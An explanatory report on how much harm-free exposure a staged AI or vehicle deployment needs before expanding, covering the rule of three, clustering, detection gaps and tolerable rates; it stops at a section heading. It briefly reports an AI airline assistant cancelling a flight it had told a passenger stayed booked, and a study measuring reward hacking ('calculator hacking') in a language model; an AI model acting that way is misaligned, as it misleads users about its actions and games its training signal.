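# How much deployment exposure is needed before expanding to the next stage

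## The question an exposure gate answers

Staged deployment means putting a new system into use on a small scale and expanding it in steps as experience with it grows. Software companies send an update to a few users before the rest, robotaxi operators begin with a handful of cars in one city, and drug developers treat dozens of patients before treating thousands. Each stage is a period of deployment with a fixed limit on its scale or setting. Before each expansion, someone has to judge whether the record so far justifies it. An exposure gate is a rule for that judgement. Under this rule, a stage must collect a stated amount of exposure, with an acceptable record of harm, before the next stage begins.

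Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, counted in a unit such as miles, tasks or user-weeks. For example, a mile on an empty motorway counts as exposure to the risk of a burst tyre, but hardly to the risk of hitting a child outside a school.

### Why systems start small

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the practice as a loop. Developers begin with enough confidence in a system to run it on a limited scale, safe operation adds to that confidence, and the added confidence justifies running it more. The worked example is the self-driving car, but the reasoning is meant to apply to the early deployment of any system.

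The expected harm from a stage is the rate of harm multiplied by the exposure, so a small stage limits the damage even when the estimated rate is wrong. Engineers have badly misjudged such rates before, even after expensive development and checking. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Flaws that cause failure this often show up early, at small scale. Real use also brings conditions that no test reproduces. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June 2026, it said that no evaluation can cover every configuration, attack or workflow (statement carried in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*).

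*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to keep a stage small: limiting the share of requests that go to the new version, the users it serves, the tools it may call and how often, the data it may touch, and its running time and budget. If the stage goes badly, the operator can restore the old version, but this doesn't undo effects outside the system, such as an email that was sent or a seat that went to another passenger. For those effects, much of the protection comes from keeping the stage small.

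Delta Air Lines released Delta Concierge, an AI assistant in its phone app, in stages. According to Delta's *Smarter journeys start here*, the airline opened it on 29 October 2025 to randomly selected members of its loyalty programme, with deliberately limited functions such as answering questions and looking up bags. Delta planned to expand access and functions in phases while staff monitored usage and gathered feedback. By June 2026 the assistant had reached 5% of app users and had just gained the ability to rebook and cancel flights. According to *Delta Reveals That The Real Business Behind Free Wi-Fi...* (2026), on the travel blog View from the Wing, a Delta executive told investors that these new functions were "working really well" and that access would expand from 5% to 100% the next month. Delta announced the opening to all members on 10 August, according to the aviation magazine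 Airways.

### What "nothing went wrong" leaves out

"Working really well" is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights the assistant had cancelled. Delta's August announcement, *More control, fewer taps*, cites "thousands of customer interactions" and strong customer satisfaction but does not separate cancellations from questions about gates and bags. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that wider access to GPT-5.6 would follow if everything went well in the limited release. The reported condition has a similar gap because it does not specify an amount of use.

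Like the executive's praise, a public complaint about Concierge leaves out the total number of cases it handled. A week before Delta's announcement, a passenger said that the assistant had cancelled a flight it had promised to keep. She had asked it to cancel the outbound half of a return trip. By her account, which View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) relays, the assistant confirmed that the flight home remained booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. This is one passenger's story on one blog. One such error in a thousand cancellations would be alarming, but one in a million might be a lower rate than that of human agents, who make the same kind of mistake.

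*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who reported no deaths or no complications in their series of keyhole operations. It points out that a complication absent from a series can still happen, at a rate as high as about 3 divided by the number of patients, at 95% confidence. A surgeon could report zero complications after 20 operations or after 2,000, but the upper limit on the rate would be about 15% in the first case and 0.15% in the second.

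The second gap is that a harm nobody looks for also leaves a clean record. A passenger who finds out at the airport that she has no ticket may buy another without complaining, and the failure is never counted. When researchers report no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, asks how many patients they studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that operators of AI agents record how many tasks users attempted, how many the system declined, passed to a person, corrected, reversed or abandoned, and how severe the failures were.

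### A booking agent in four stages

A hypothetical travel company has an AI agent that changes customers' bookings. The company plans four stages, of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tasks. For now, a serious harm is a mistake by the agent that makes a customer lose the trip or spend a large sum to save it. The company will accept at most one serious harm per 100,000 tasks, which is its tolerable rate. At exactly that rate, the agent would seriously harm about 100 customers in the last stage.

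The basic model treats each task as a toss of a very lopsided coin. Every task has the same probability p of ending in a serious harm, and the outcome of one task has no influence on any other. The number of harms in n tasks then follows the binomial distribution, the model that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies to small medical trials, with patients in place of tasks. The probability of exactly x harms is

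n! / (x! (n − x)!) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

and the probability of none at all is (1 − p)^n. When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answers with less work. It needs only the expected number of harms, λ = np. The probability of exactly x harms becomes e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, and the probability of a clean stage is e^(−λ). The Poisson form also suits exposure that does not come in separate trials, such as miles or hours.

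The table applies this to three versions of the agent. Each cell shows the expected number of serious harms during the stage, followed by the probability that none occur.

| Tasks in the stage | One harm per million (ten times safer than required) | One per 100,000 (the tolerable rate) | One per 10,000 (ten times too dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01; 99% | 0.1; 90% | 1; 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.1; 90% | 1; 37% | 10; 0.005% |
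| 1 million | 1; 37% | 10; 0.005% | 100; practically nil |
| 10 million | 10; 0.005% | 100; practically nil | 1,000; practically nil |

An agent that causes serious harm at ten times the acceptable rate has a better than one in three chance of completing the 10,000 tasks of the first stage without causing any. Over 100,000 tasks, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. A record free of serious harm is therefore only weak evidence after 10,000 tasks that an agent is safer than this, but strong evidence after 100,000.

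Delta's "thousands" would fall above or inside the first row. Suppose it means 5,000 tasks. Even if all of them were cancellations, an assistant that ruined one trip in 10,000 would still have a 61% chance of completing them without a failure.

### What the model takes for granted

The constant-rate model allows some tasks to be riskier than others. Cancelling half of a return ticket, for example, may be far more dangerous than moving a hotel booking by a day. But the mix of tasks must stay the same, so that a task picked at random from the next stage is as likely to cause harm as one picked from the last. Bishop and colleagues describe how this can fail for vehicles. The developer may upgrade the software between stages, collect its miles only in summer, or run a single test car that cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will drive. Delta's random choice of early users helps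 keep the mix the same, since keen volunteers might ask for different things from everybody else. Adding cancellations months after the beta began changes the mix, because half a year of questions about gates and bags includes no exposure to the risk of wrongly cancelling a flight.

Harms are independent when one harm makes another neither more nor less likely. A shared cause does not by itself violate this assumption. View from the Wing correctly notes that a bad human agent damages one reservation at a time, while a defective AI workflow can damage thousands identically. But if the defect causes harm whenever a customer cancels half of a return ticket, and customers make that request at unrelated moments, the harms still arrive independently, only at a higher rate.

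The model fails when one event causes many harms together, such as a storm that sends thousands of stranded passengers to the agent in one night, or a change in the ticketing system that the agent misreads. Suppose serious harms come only in batches of 100 but still average one per 100,000 tasks. A batch then arrives on average once in 10 million tasks, and a stage of 1 million tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no serious harms, compared with 0.005% if harms were independent and had the same average rate. Bishop and colleagues argue that independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. This seems right for cars that crash one at a time, but it needs checking for one piece of software that serves every customer at once.

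### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can let a dangerous system expand or hold back a safe one. The harm from the first error is obvious. The second also hurts people, though they are harder to identify. They go without a better service or stay with an older one that makes more mistakes. OpenAI complained of the second error over GPT-5.6, whose release was limited at the US government's request to about 20 partners the government had approved. NDTV Profit reported the company's objection that such a process keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems against attack. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the argument holds wherever the new system is safer than whatever it would replace.

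Once the exposure is fixed, a gate can usually make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. If the company expands the booking agent after its stage of 100,000 tasks only when it has seen no serious harm, an agent ten times safer than required fails about 10% of the time, and an agent twice as dangerous as allowed passes 14% of the time. If the company decides that stopping a good agent over a single accident is too harsh and allows two, the safe agent almost never fails, but the dangerous one passes 68% of the time.

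More exposure lets the company reduce both errors. With 1 million tasks and a limit of five harms, each of these two agents gets the wrong verdict less than once in a thousand tries. But the dangerous agent seriously harms about 20 customers before anyone stops it, and an agent exactly at the tolerable rate, which the company has said it would accept, passes only 7% of the time.

An early accident is ambiguous for the same reason. At the tolerable rate, the agent has roughly a 10% chance of causing at least one serious harm in its first 10,000 tasks; at ten times that rate, the chance is 63%. Bishop and colleagues make the general point that an accident may be bad luck for an acceptable system or the end of a lucky run for an unacceptable one. An early accident is therefore a reason to investigate before expanding, but not enough evidence to determine whether the system is acceptable.

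### Three kinds of harm

How much a gate can do depends on how often the harm occurs and on whether anyone can recover from it.

A deployment stage can measure how often a harm occurs if the harm is frequent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used automated graders to measure how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. One misbehaviour, which the paper calls calculator hacking, turned up in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The paper classes it as reward hacking, a shortcut that earns a model credit in training without doing what its makers wanted. At that rate, a stage of 10,000 conversations would show three or four cases. A stage of 100,000 would show about 35, which is enough to estimate the rate and notice if it doubled. The booking agent's frequent harms probably include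 wrong dates and misspelt names. The gate can measure the rate of such errors directly, provided that someone detects them.

A stage will probably not reveal rare harms, even those that are likely at full scale. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model can give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, because every request is another chance of failure. Suppose the booking agent gives a customer's itinerary to somebody who is stalking her once in a million tasks. There is a 90% chance that this never happens in the first two stages, but it would happen about ten times in the last. The company therefore can't rely on its early stages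 to reveal this harm and needs other evidence, such as tests before release, simulation, or less serious privacy failures that happen in the same way.

Other harms could be irreversible after happening once. An agent with wide permissions might erase the company's reservation records together with the backups. The rate per task is the wrong measure for such harms. Bishop and colleagues distinguish decision-makers who care how many accidents occur, because each has a price, from those who care whether any occurs at all. The company can take the first view of wrong dates, but it has to take the second view of losing all its records. A gate that reacts only after such a loss has already failed, and it is much harder to say whether any amount of clean operation can put a useful upper limit on the risk. The company would gain more from removing the agent's permission to delete backups than from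 running another million tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for release criteria that reflect an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the scope of what it can do.

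## Defining the harm, the unit of exposure and the tolerable rate

The travel company defines a serious harm as a mistake that makes a customer lose the trip or spend a large sum to save it. This is loose enough that two employees could read the same complaints and count different numbers of harms. A family of four that misses its flight might count as one harm or four. A customer who typed the wrong date herself might count if the agent had reason to query it. Under a rule that allows two harms, either case can determine whether the agent expands, so the company should decide how to count such cases before the stage begins, while nobody knows which answer would suit the company.

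Under a tighter definition, a harm event might be one booking that the agent changed, or failed to change, contrary to the customer's request, so that at least one traveller missed the trip, arrived more than 24 hours late or paid more than $500 to avoid either outcome. The family then counts as one harm event and the mistyped date as none. The definition also determines when a task can count as harmless. A traveller whose return flight the agent wrongly cancelled in March may not find out until they reach the airport in June. If the company finishes its 100,000th task in March, it cannot yet count all 100,000 as harmless exposure, because many of the trips have not happened yet.

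The company can test its definition by giving two reviewers the same cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that even clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress were desirable. For rare harms, the useful measure is the share of flagged tasks that both reviewers flagged. Overall agreement is a poor measure because two reviewers who each flag one task in a thousand, and never the same one, still agree on 99.8% of the tasks.

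The worst harms provide the fewest cases to count. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), in its 2024 guidance for makers of driverless vehicles, accepts deaths, injuries, collisions or impact energy as possible measures of safety. It warns that crash databases record severity differently and contain few of the most severe cases. A maker that counts collisions gets an answer sooner than one that counts deaths, but then has to show that the two are correlated. The travel company would do best to count wrong dates and lost trips separately and compare each with its own tolerable rate.

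Some events are easy to count but only loosely connected to the harm. In California, companies testing self-driving cars reported disengagements, the occasions when the driver or the software ended automated driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of disengagements depends on the routes and testing strategy a company chooses as well as on how well its cars drive. Federal crash reports are closer to the harm, but several reports can describe one crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

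### Choosing the unit

Suppose the booking agent completes its stage of 100,000 tasks without a serious harm. The tasks took a million messages and came from 500 customers, many of them firms that book for their staff. Dividing 3 by the number of cases, as with the surgeons' operations, gives very different upper bounds depending on whether a case is a task, a message or a customer.

| Unit | Exposure | Upper bound | Tolerable rate in the same unit |
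|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 million | 3 per million | 1 per million |
| Task | 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
| Customer | 500 | 6 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |

The bound per message is 2,000 times lower than the bound per customer, but in every row the bound is three times the tolerable rate for that unit. Dividing tasks into messages adds no evidence. Comparing a record in one unit with a limit in another is misleading.

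OpenAI's estimates show how much rates per message and per user can differ. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the second figure at about 560,000 people a week, based on about 800 million weekly users. For suicide, the estimates are 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, but the two figures use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

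A good unit is one in which opportunities for harm arise at a fairly steady rate. Miles meet this standard only roughly. Salako and Zhao, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), use the mile for self-driving cars but call it a coarse model, since it assumes that the software encounters things it must respond to at a constant rate per mile. A limit per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which allows five deaths per billion miles for a shuttle averaging 20 miles per hour but only two for a coach averaging 50. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours for aircraft because time exposed to risk relates best to people's lives. If most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, however, a rate per hour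 makes an airline with long flights look safer than it is.

A single message is too small a unit for harms that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, so a reviewer who reads each message separately might miss them. User-weeks suit such harms better, although a week with one question counts as much as a week with 500.

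### Working back from the next stage

The tolerable rate should be based on the next stage, where the harm would occur, even though the evidence comes from the completed one. It is the number of harms the company would accept in the next stage divided by the planned exposure. If the travel company would accept about 100 serious harms in 10 million tasks, its limit is one per 100,000 tasks. If it would accept only 20, the limit is one per 500,000. The calculation also needs an end date. If the agent handles 10 million tasks a year for five years, a limit of one per 100,000 means accepting about 500 serious harms.

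If the tolerable rate stays fixed, the number of harms it allows grows with the deployment. A company that accepts at most ten serious harms in any stage needs a stricter limit before each larger stage: one per 10,000 tasks before a stage of 100,000 tasks, one per 100,000 before a stage of 1 million, and one per million before a stage of 10 million.

The European limit on deaths is a fixed rate, but it has operated alongside a cap on vehicle registrations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) restates the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle and begins to lift it, starting with automated valet parking. If each vehicle ran for 4,000 hours a year, the suggested limit would correspond to 0.6 deaths a year for 1,500 vehicles and 40 for 100,000.

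### Absolute and relative limits

The company could instead set a relative limit, based on the rate at which its human agents cause the same harm. If they ruin one booking in 50,000, an AI agent that merely matches them would seriously harm 200 customers in the last stage, twice what the absolute limit allows. If they ruin one in 500,000, an AI agent that just meets the absolute limit would harm 100 customers where people would have harmed 20. The company can require both limits, since the absolute limit controls the total harm and the relative limit keeps the new system from being worse than the one it replaces.

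A relative limit requires measuring the baseline in the same way as the AI agent. Lin and colleagues argue that the outcomes, exposure, operating conditions and data collection must match for a comparison. If the company learns of human errors only from complaints but audits the AI agent's tasks one by one, the AI agent will look worse than it is.

Many absolute limits began as benchmarks. The European figure draws on accident data for existing buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar services. The JRC notes that the figure does not reflect the performance of careful, competent drivers, which the regulation also calls for manufacturers to consider where data exist. A limit based on those drivers would presumably be stricter, because the accident data include drunk and reckless drivers.

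Aviation's limit for aircraft systems has a similar origin. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, allows at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined, and describes this rate as no worse than the past record. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the past record at four per 10 million hours, so by its figure the limit is a fourfold improvement.

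The aviation guidance then assumes, arbitrarily by its own account, that about 100 different failure conditions could bring an aircraft down. Dividing the limit equally among them gives each a limit of one per billion hours. This division helps engineers who analyse a design part by part, but it makes field evidence harder to get. If the travel company split its limit equally among ten kinds of mistake, it would need ten times as many tasks to test each share as to test the whole limit.

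### Cases that come in clusters

The 500 customers brought an average of 200 tasks each. If the agent misreads one firm's travel policy, it may spoil several of that firm's bookings. If it reads the policy correctly, 200 clean tasks from that firm may show little more than 20 would. Statisticians discount for such similarity by dividing the exposure by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of cases per cluster, here a customer, and r is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. The result is the effective exposure. For a rare harm, r is roughly the chance that any other given task from the same customer also goes wrong once one has.

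| r | Design effect | Effective exposure (tasks) | Upper bound after no harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 33,400 | 9 per 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 4,800 | 63 per 100,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 600 per 100,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between a customer's tasks cuts the effective sample size by two thirds. A customer who suffers one harm can then expect about two more among the other 199 tasks, so harms tend to occur in groups of three and the company has a third as many separate chances to see any. *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial from PlasmoGenEpi, explains that at a correlation of 1 the effective sample size falls to the number of clusters, here the customers.

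If no serious harms occur during a stage, the company cannot estimate r for them. It can check whether more common errors, such as wrong dates, cluster in the same accounts, or it can assume a high value for r. It can also recruit more customers so that each supplies fewer of the tasks. With 100,000 tasks from 10,000 customers, ten each, an r of 0.01 leaves an effective exposure of about 92,000. The formula is for clusters of equal size, so the effective exposure would be lower if a single travel agency supplied half the tasks.

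### Harms nobody notices

Suppose the company detects only a share d of serious harms. Harms that occur at rate p then enter the record at rate pd. A clean record of n tasks puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the recorded rate, and therefore about 3/(nd) on the true rate. If the company detects one serious harm in five, d is 0.2, and 100,000 clean tasks give an upper bound of 3/20,000, or 15 per 100,000. To support its limit of one per 100,000, the company would need 1.5 million clean tasks, compared with 300,000 if it detected every serious harm.

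Clustering and poor detection can occur together. With r at 0.01 and d at 0.2, multiplying the two discounts gives an upper bound of about 45 per 100,000. This bound is right if the company notices either all of a customer's harms or none. If it has a separate one-in-five chance of noticing each harm, it will detect at least one in a group of three about half the time, and the bound is about 18 per 100,000.

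The value of d is uncertain. To estimate it, the company could fully audit a random sample of tasks and calculate what share of the errors customers had reported, but most of those errors would be minor, and people complain more readily about a lost trip than about a misspelt name. Automated detection produces false alarms, which OpenAI says its system must tolerate to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, though it does not publish that share. If the booking agent causes one serious harm in 100,000 tasks and an automated check wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, staff have to read about 100 false alarms for each real harm.

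### Failures recorded without their type

A record that includes every failure can still mislead if it omits what kind each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. To tell these apart, an analyst has to reconstruct from the data what would have happened if the car had not braked, because nobody can observe it.

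Salako and Muhammad use a cautious method. The assessor states only the prior beliefs about the monitor that the evidence justifies, then calculates the lowest confidence in the safety claim that is compatible with them. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion checks, and wants 95% confidence in an upper bound on its failure rate. As long as the monitor never fails, missing failure types make no difference.

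Then the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean checks. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10¹³ more clean checks to regain 95% confidence. One who knows only that something failed concludes that about 10¹⁰ are enough. If the monitor runs ten checks a second, one car would have to drive for roughly 32,000 years to satisfy the first assessor and 32 years to satisfy the second.

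The larger figure applies only if the assessor has evidence that neither type of failure can be arbitrarily rare. Without that evidence, no amount of failure-free operation restores the lost confidence, because the assessor could have believed that a good monitor almost never makes this mistake. A single instance would then strongly suggest that the monitor is bad.

The assessor with the less detailed record is therefore too optimistic, despite using a cautious method. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and taking the lowest confidence. Their reliability targets are illustrative and they compare worst cases, so the thousandfold gap is not a general correction factor. For the booking agent, an easier precaution is to record with each harm whether the agent did something the customer had not requested or failed to do something she had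 requested.

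## How much exposure without a harm supports a claim

The upper bounds so far have come from dividing 3 by the number of cases. The 3 comes from the probability of a clean record of n tasks, (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the rate of harm p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

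p ≈ 3/n.

When no harm has occurred, the rule of three sets an upper bound on the harm rate of 3 divided by the number of cases. If the true rate were any higher, a record with no harms would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule slightly overstates the bound for short records. For the surgeon with 20 operations, it gives 15%, while Eypasch and colleagues give the exact bound as 14%. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) report in *The First Positive* that the two agree to the nearest percentage point above 30 cases.

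The rule became widely known through medicine, after Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells its main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan, which is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. To show at 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse, the doctors would need about 2,000 patients without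 a reaction.

Twelve years later, Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered that claim premature or even irresponsible if it rested on a single study. Researchers often left out the upper bound. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) explains that the usual approximate formulas for calculating it do not work when nobody has suffered an adverse effect.

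### How the requirement grows

The constant 3 applies to 95% confidence. For another confidence level C, the constant is −ln(1 − C), which is 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%. Dividing the constant by the rate gives the exposure needed, as long as no harm occurs.

| Rate to support | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,610 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,100 |
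| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.61 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 30 million | 46.1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 300 million | 461 million |

The required exposure depends far more on the maximum harm rate being claimed than on the confidence level. Making that rate ten times lower requires ten times the exposure, while moving from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles it. Settling for 90% confidence instead of 95% reduces the required number of tasks by less than a quarter. At 10 million tasks a year, the travel company would need 30 years without a serious harm to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100 million.

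The company needs 300,000 clean tasks to show with 95% confidence that it meets its actual limit of one serious harm per 100,000 tasks. The first two stages contain 110,000. If all of them are clean, the 95% upper bound is 2.7 serious harms per 100,000 tasks, and the company can be only 67% confident that it meets its limit. To reach 95% before the third stage, it would have to extend the second from 100,000 tasks to 290,000. Clustering or poor detection would raise the requirement further.

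### Records that contain harms

Over hundreds of thousands of tasks, even an acceptable agent may cause a serious harm. The same reasoning still gives an upper bound. If the record contains x harms, the bound comes from the expected number λ at which x or fewer harms would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^x/x!) = 0.05.

The bound on the rate is λ divided by the exposure. For zero, one, two, three and four harms, λ is 3.00, 4.74, 6.30, 7.75 and 9.15. For x harms, λ is half the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2(x + 1) degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

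Suppose the booking agent causes one serious harm in 300,000 tasks. The observed rate is a third of the limit, but the upper bound is 4.74/300,000, or 1.6 per 100,000, so the record no longer supports the claim. The company would need 474,000 tasks with no more than that one harm. Before the stage begins, it should choose which gate to use: no harms in 300,000 tasks, or at most one in 474,000. If it starts with the shorter gate and adds 174,000 tasks only after seeing a harm, an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

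All these bounds are one-sided, so the entire 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher than the bound. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit and usually splits the risk into 2.5% at each end. After one harm, its upper limit is 5.57/n instead of 4.74/n. After no harms, the lower limit is zero, and the true rate cannot be below it. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's statistics software, warns that a nominal 95% interval then provides 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.69/n, so an analyst who relied on it would ask the travel company for 369,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000.

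The one-sided bound is the natural choice for an exposure gate, since a low harm rate is no reason to hold an agent back. But analysts need to state which kind of bound they are using, because different methods can produce similar numbers. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an interval from 0.1/N to 4.7/N after one event in N observations. The upper end is close to the one-sided bound of 4.74/N, but it comes from a two-sided interval that Cook derives from Bayesian assumptions.

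### How often a good agent fails

A gate that requires exactly 300,000 tasks without a serious harm will pass an agent that causes harm at the tolerable rate 5% of the time. It also stops many agents whose deployment the company would want to expand. An agent ten times safer than required causes 0.3 serious harms on average over 300,000 tasks, so it passes with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. An agent twice as safe as required passes only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would have to be about 28 times safer than required.

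The company can improve these odds by running a longer gate that allows some harms. An agent whose harm rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each gate in the table.

| Serious harms allowed | Tasks required | Passes if ten times safer than the limit | Passes if twice as safe as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% | 39% |
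| 3 | 775,000 | 99% | 46% |
| 4 | 915,000 | 99.7% | 52% |

The zero-harm gate needs the fewest tasks to support the claim. But if a company expects its agent to be about ten times safer than the limit, allowing one harm seems better. This takes 58% more tasks but lowers the chance of rejecting such an agent from 26% to 8%. A wrongful rejection could easily take more time than the extra tasks, since the company would have to investigate the harm, perhaps change the agent, and then collect new evidence.

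If the agent's rate of serious harm is half the limit, a gate of this size is not much use. For the agent to have a 90% chance of passing, the gate would need to cover about 2.55 million tasks and allow up to 17 serious harms. The first three stages together supply 1.11 million tasks.

Longer gates also let a dangerous agent do more damage before it fails the gate. If the company halts the agent as soon as it exceeds the allowed number of harms, a zero-harm gate ends with the first harmed customer and a four-harm gate with the fifth. Harms discovered late would add to both counts. The company may accept the additional harms if they are lost trips, but not if they are the loss of all its reservation records.

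### Mistaking the bound for an estimate

After 300,000 tasks without a serious harm, the company can say that the rate of serious harm is probably no higher than one per 100,000. That bound is a pessimistic value still consistent with the record, and the actual rate could be far lower, so the company should not expect 100 serious harms in the next 10 million tasks.

The observed rate, zero, is no better as a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. This approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For the booking agent, it gives 0.13 serious harms per 100,000 tasks, less than a seventh of the bound.

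Such an estimate can help with planning, but it only weakly supports a claim of improvement. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital where staff had misplaced about 2 of 500 feeding tubes. The hospital then required a consultant to check an X-ray before anyone used a tube, and the next 125 tubes caused no known complications. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, while the proposed formula gives 0.32%, a little below the old rate of 0.4%. Quigley and colleagues take the lower figure to suggest that the check reduced the risk. But even if the check had made no difference, there would have been a 61% chance of no complications in 125 tubes, so the hospital could not tell from this record whether the check was worth the consultant's time.

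Using the bound as a cautious estimate of one risk can also lead to understating another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Someone who wanted to be conservative about the test might take 3/13,000 as its false-alarm rate. That makes a false alarm look likely and puts the baby's chance of having the disorder at about 1.7%. Using an estimate of the rate that also drew on expert knowledge of the test, Winkler and colleagues put the chance at 5.3%.

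The travel company could make a similar mistake with its benchmark rate. If it has reviewed only 10,000 bookings by human agents and found no serious harm, the upper bound on their rate of serious harm is 3 per 10,000. If the company used that bound as the benchmark, the AI agent would have an easier benchmark to meet when fewer human bookings had been reviewed.

### What 95% confidence means

When a clean record supports a claim at 95% confidence, an agent exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of producing that record. This does not mean that the agent has a 95% probability of being safe. To work out the chance that an agent with a clean record is over the limit, the company would also need to know how common agents over the limit were to begin with.

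In a hypothetical group of 1,000 different booking agents, 100 have one-tenth of the harm rate the limit allows and 900 are just over the limit. To pass the gate, each agent must complete 300,000 tasks without a harm. About 74 of the safe agents and 45 of the others pass, so 38% of the agents that pass are over the limit. If instead 900 of the agents are safe and 100 are not, about 667 safe agents and 5 others pass, and fewer than 1% of those that pass are over the limit.

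The method's guarantee holds in both cases because it covers all the records the method is applied to, including those with harms. About 95% of the agents over the limit failed. But a decision-maker with one clean record is interested in the agents that passed, and the probability that one of those is within the limit depends on prior confidence, the probability given to the safety claim before any field experience.

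### Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights

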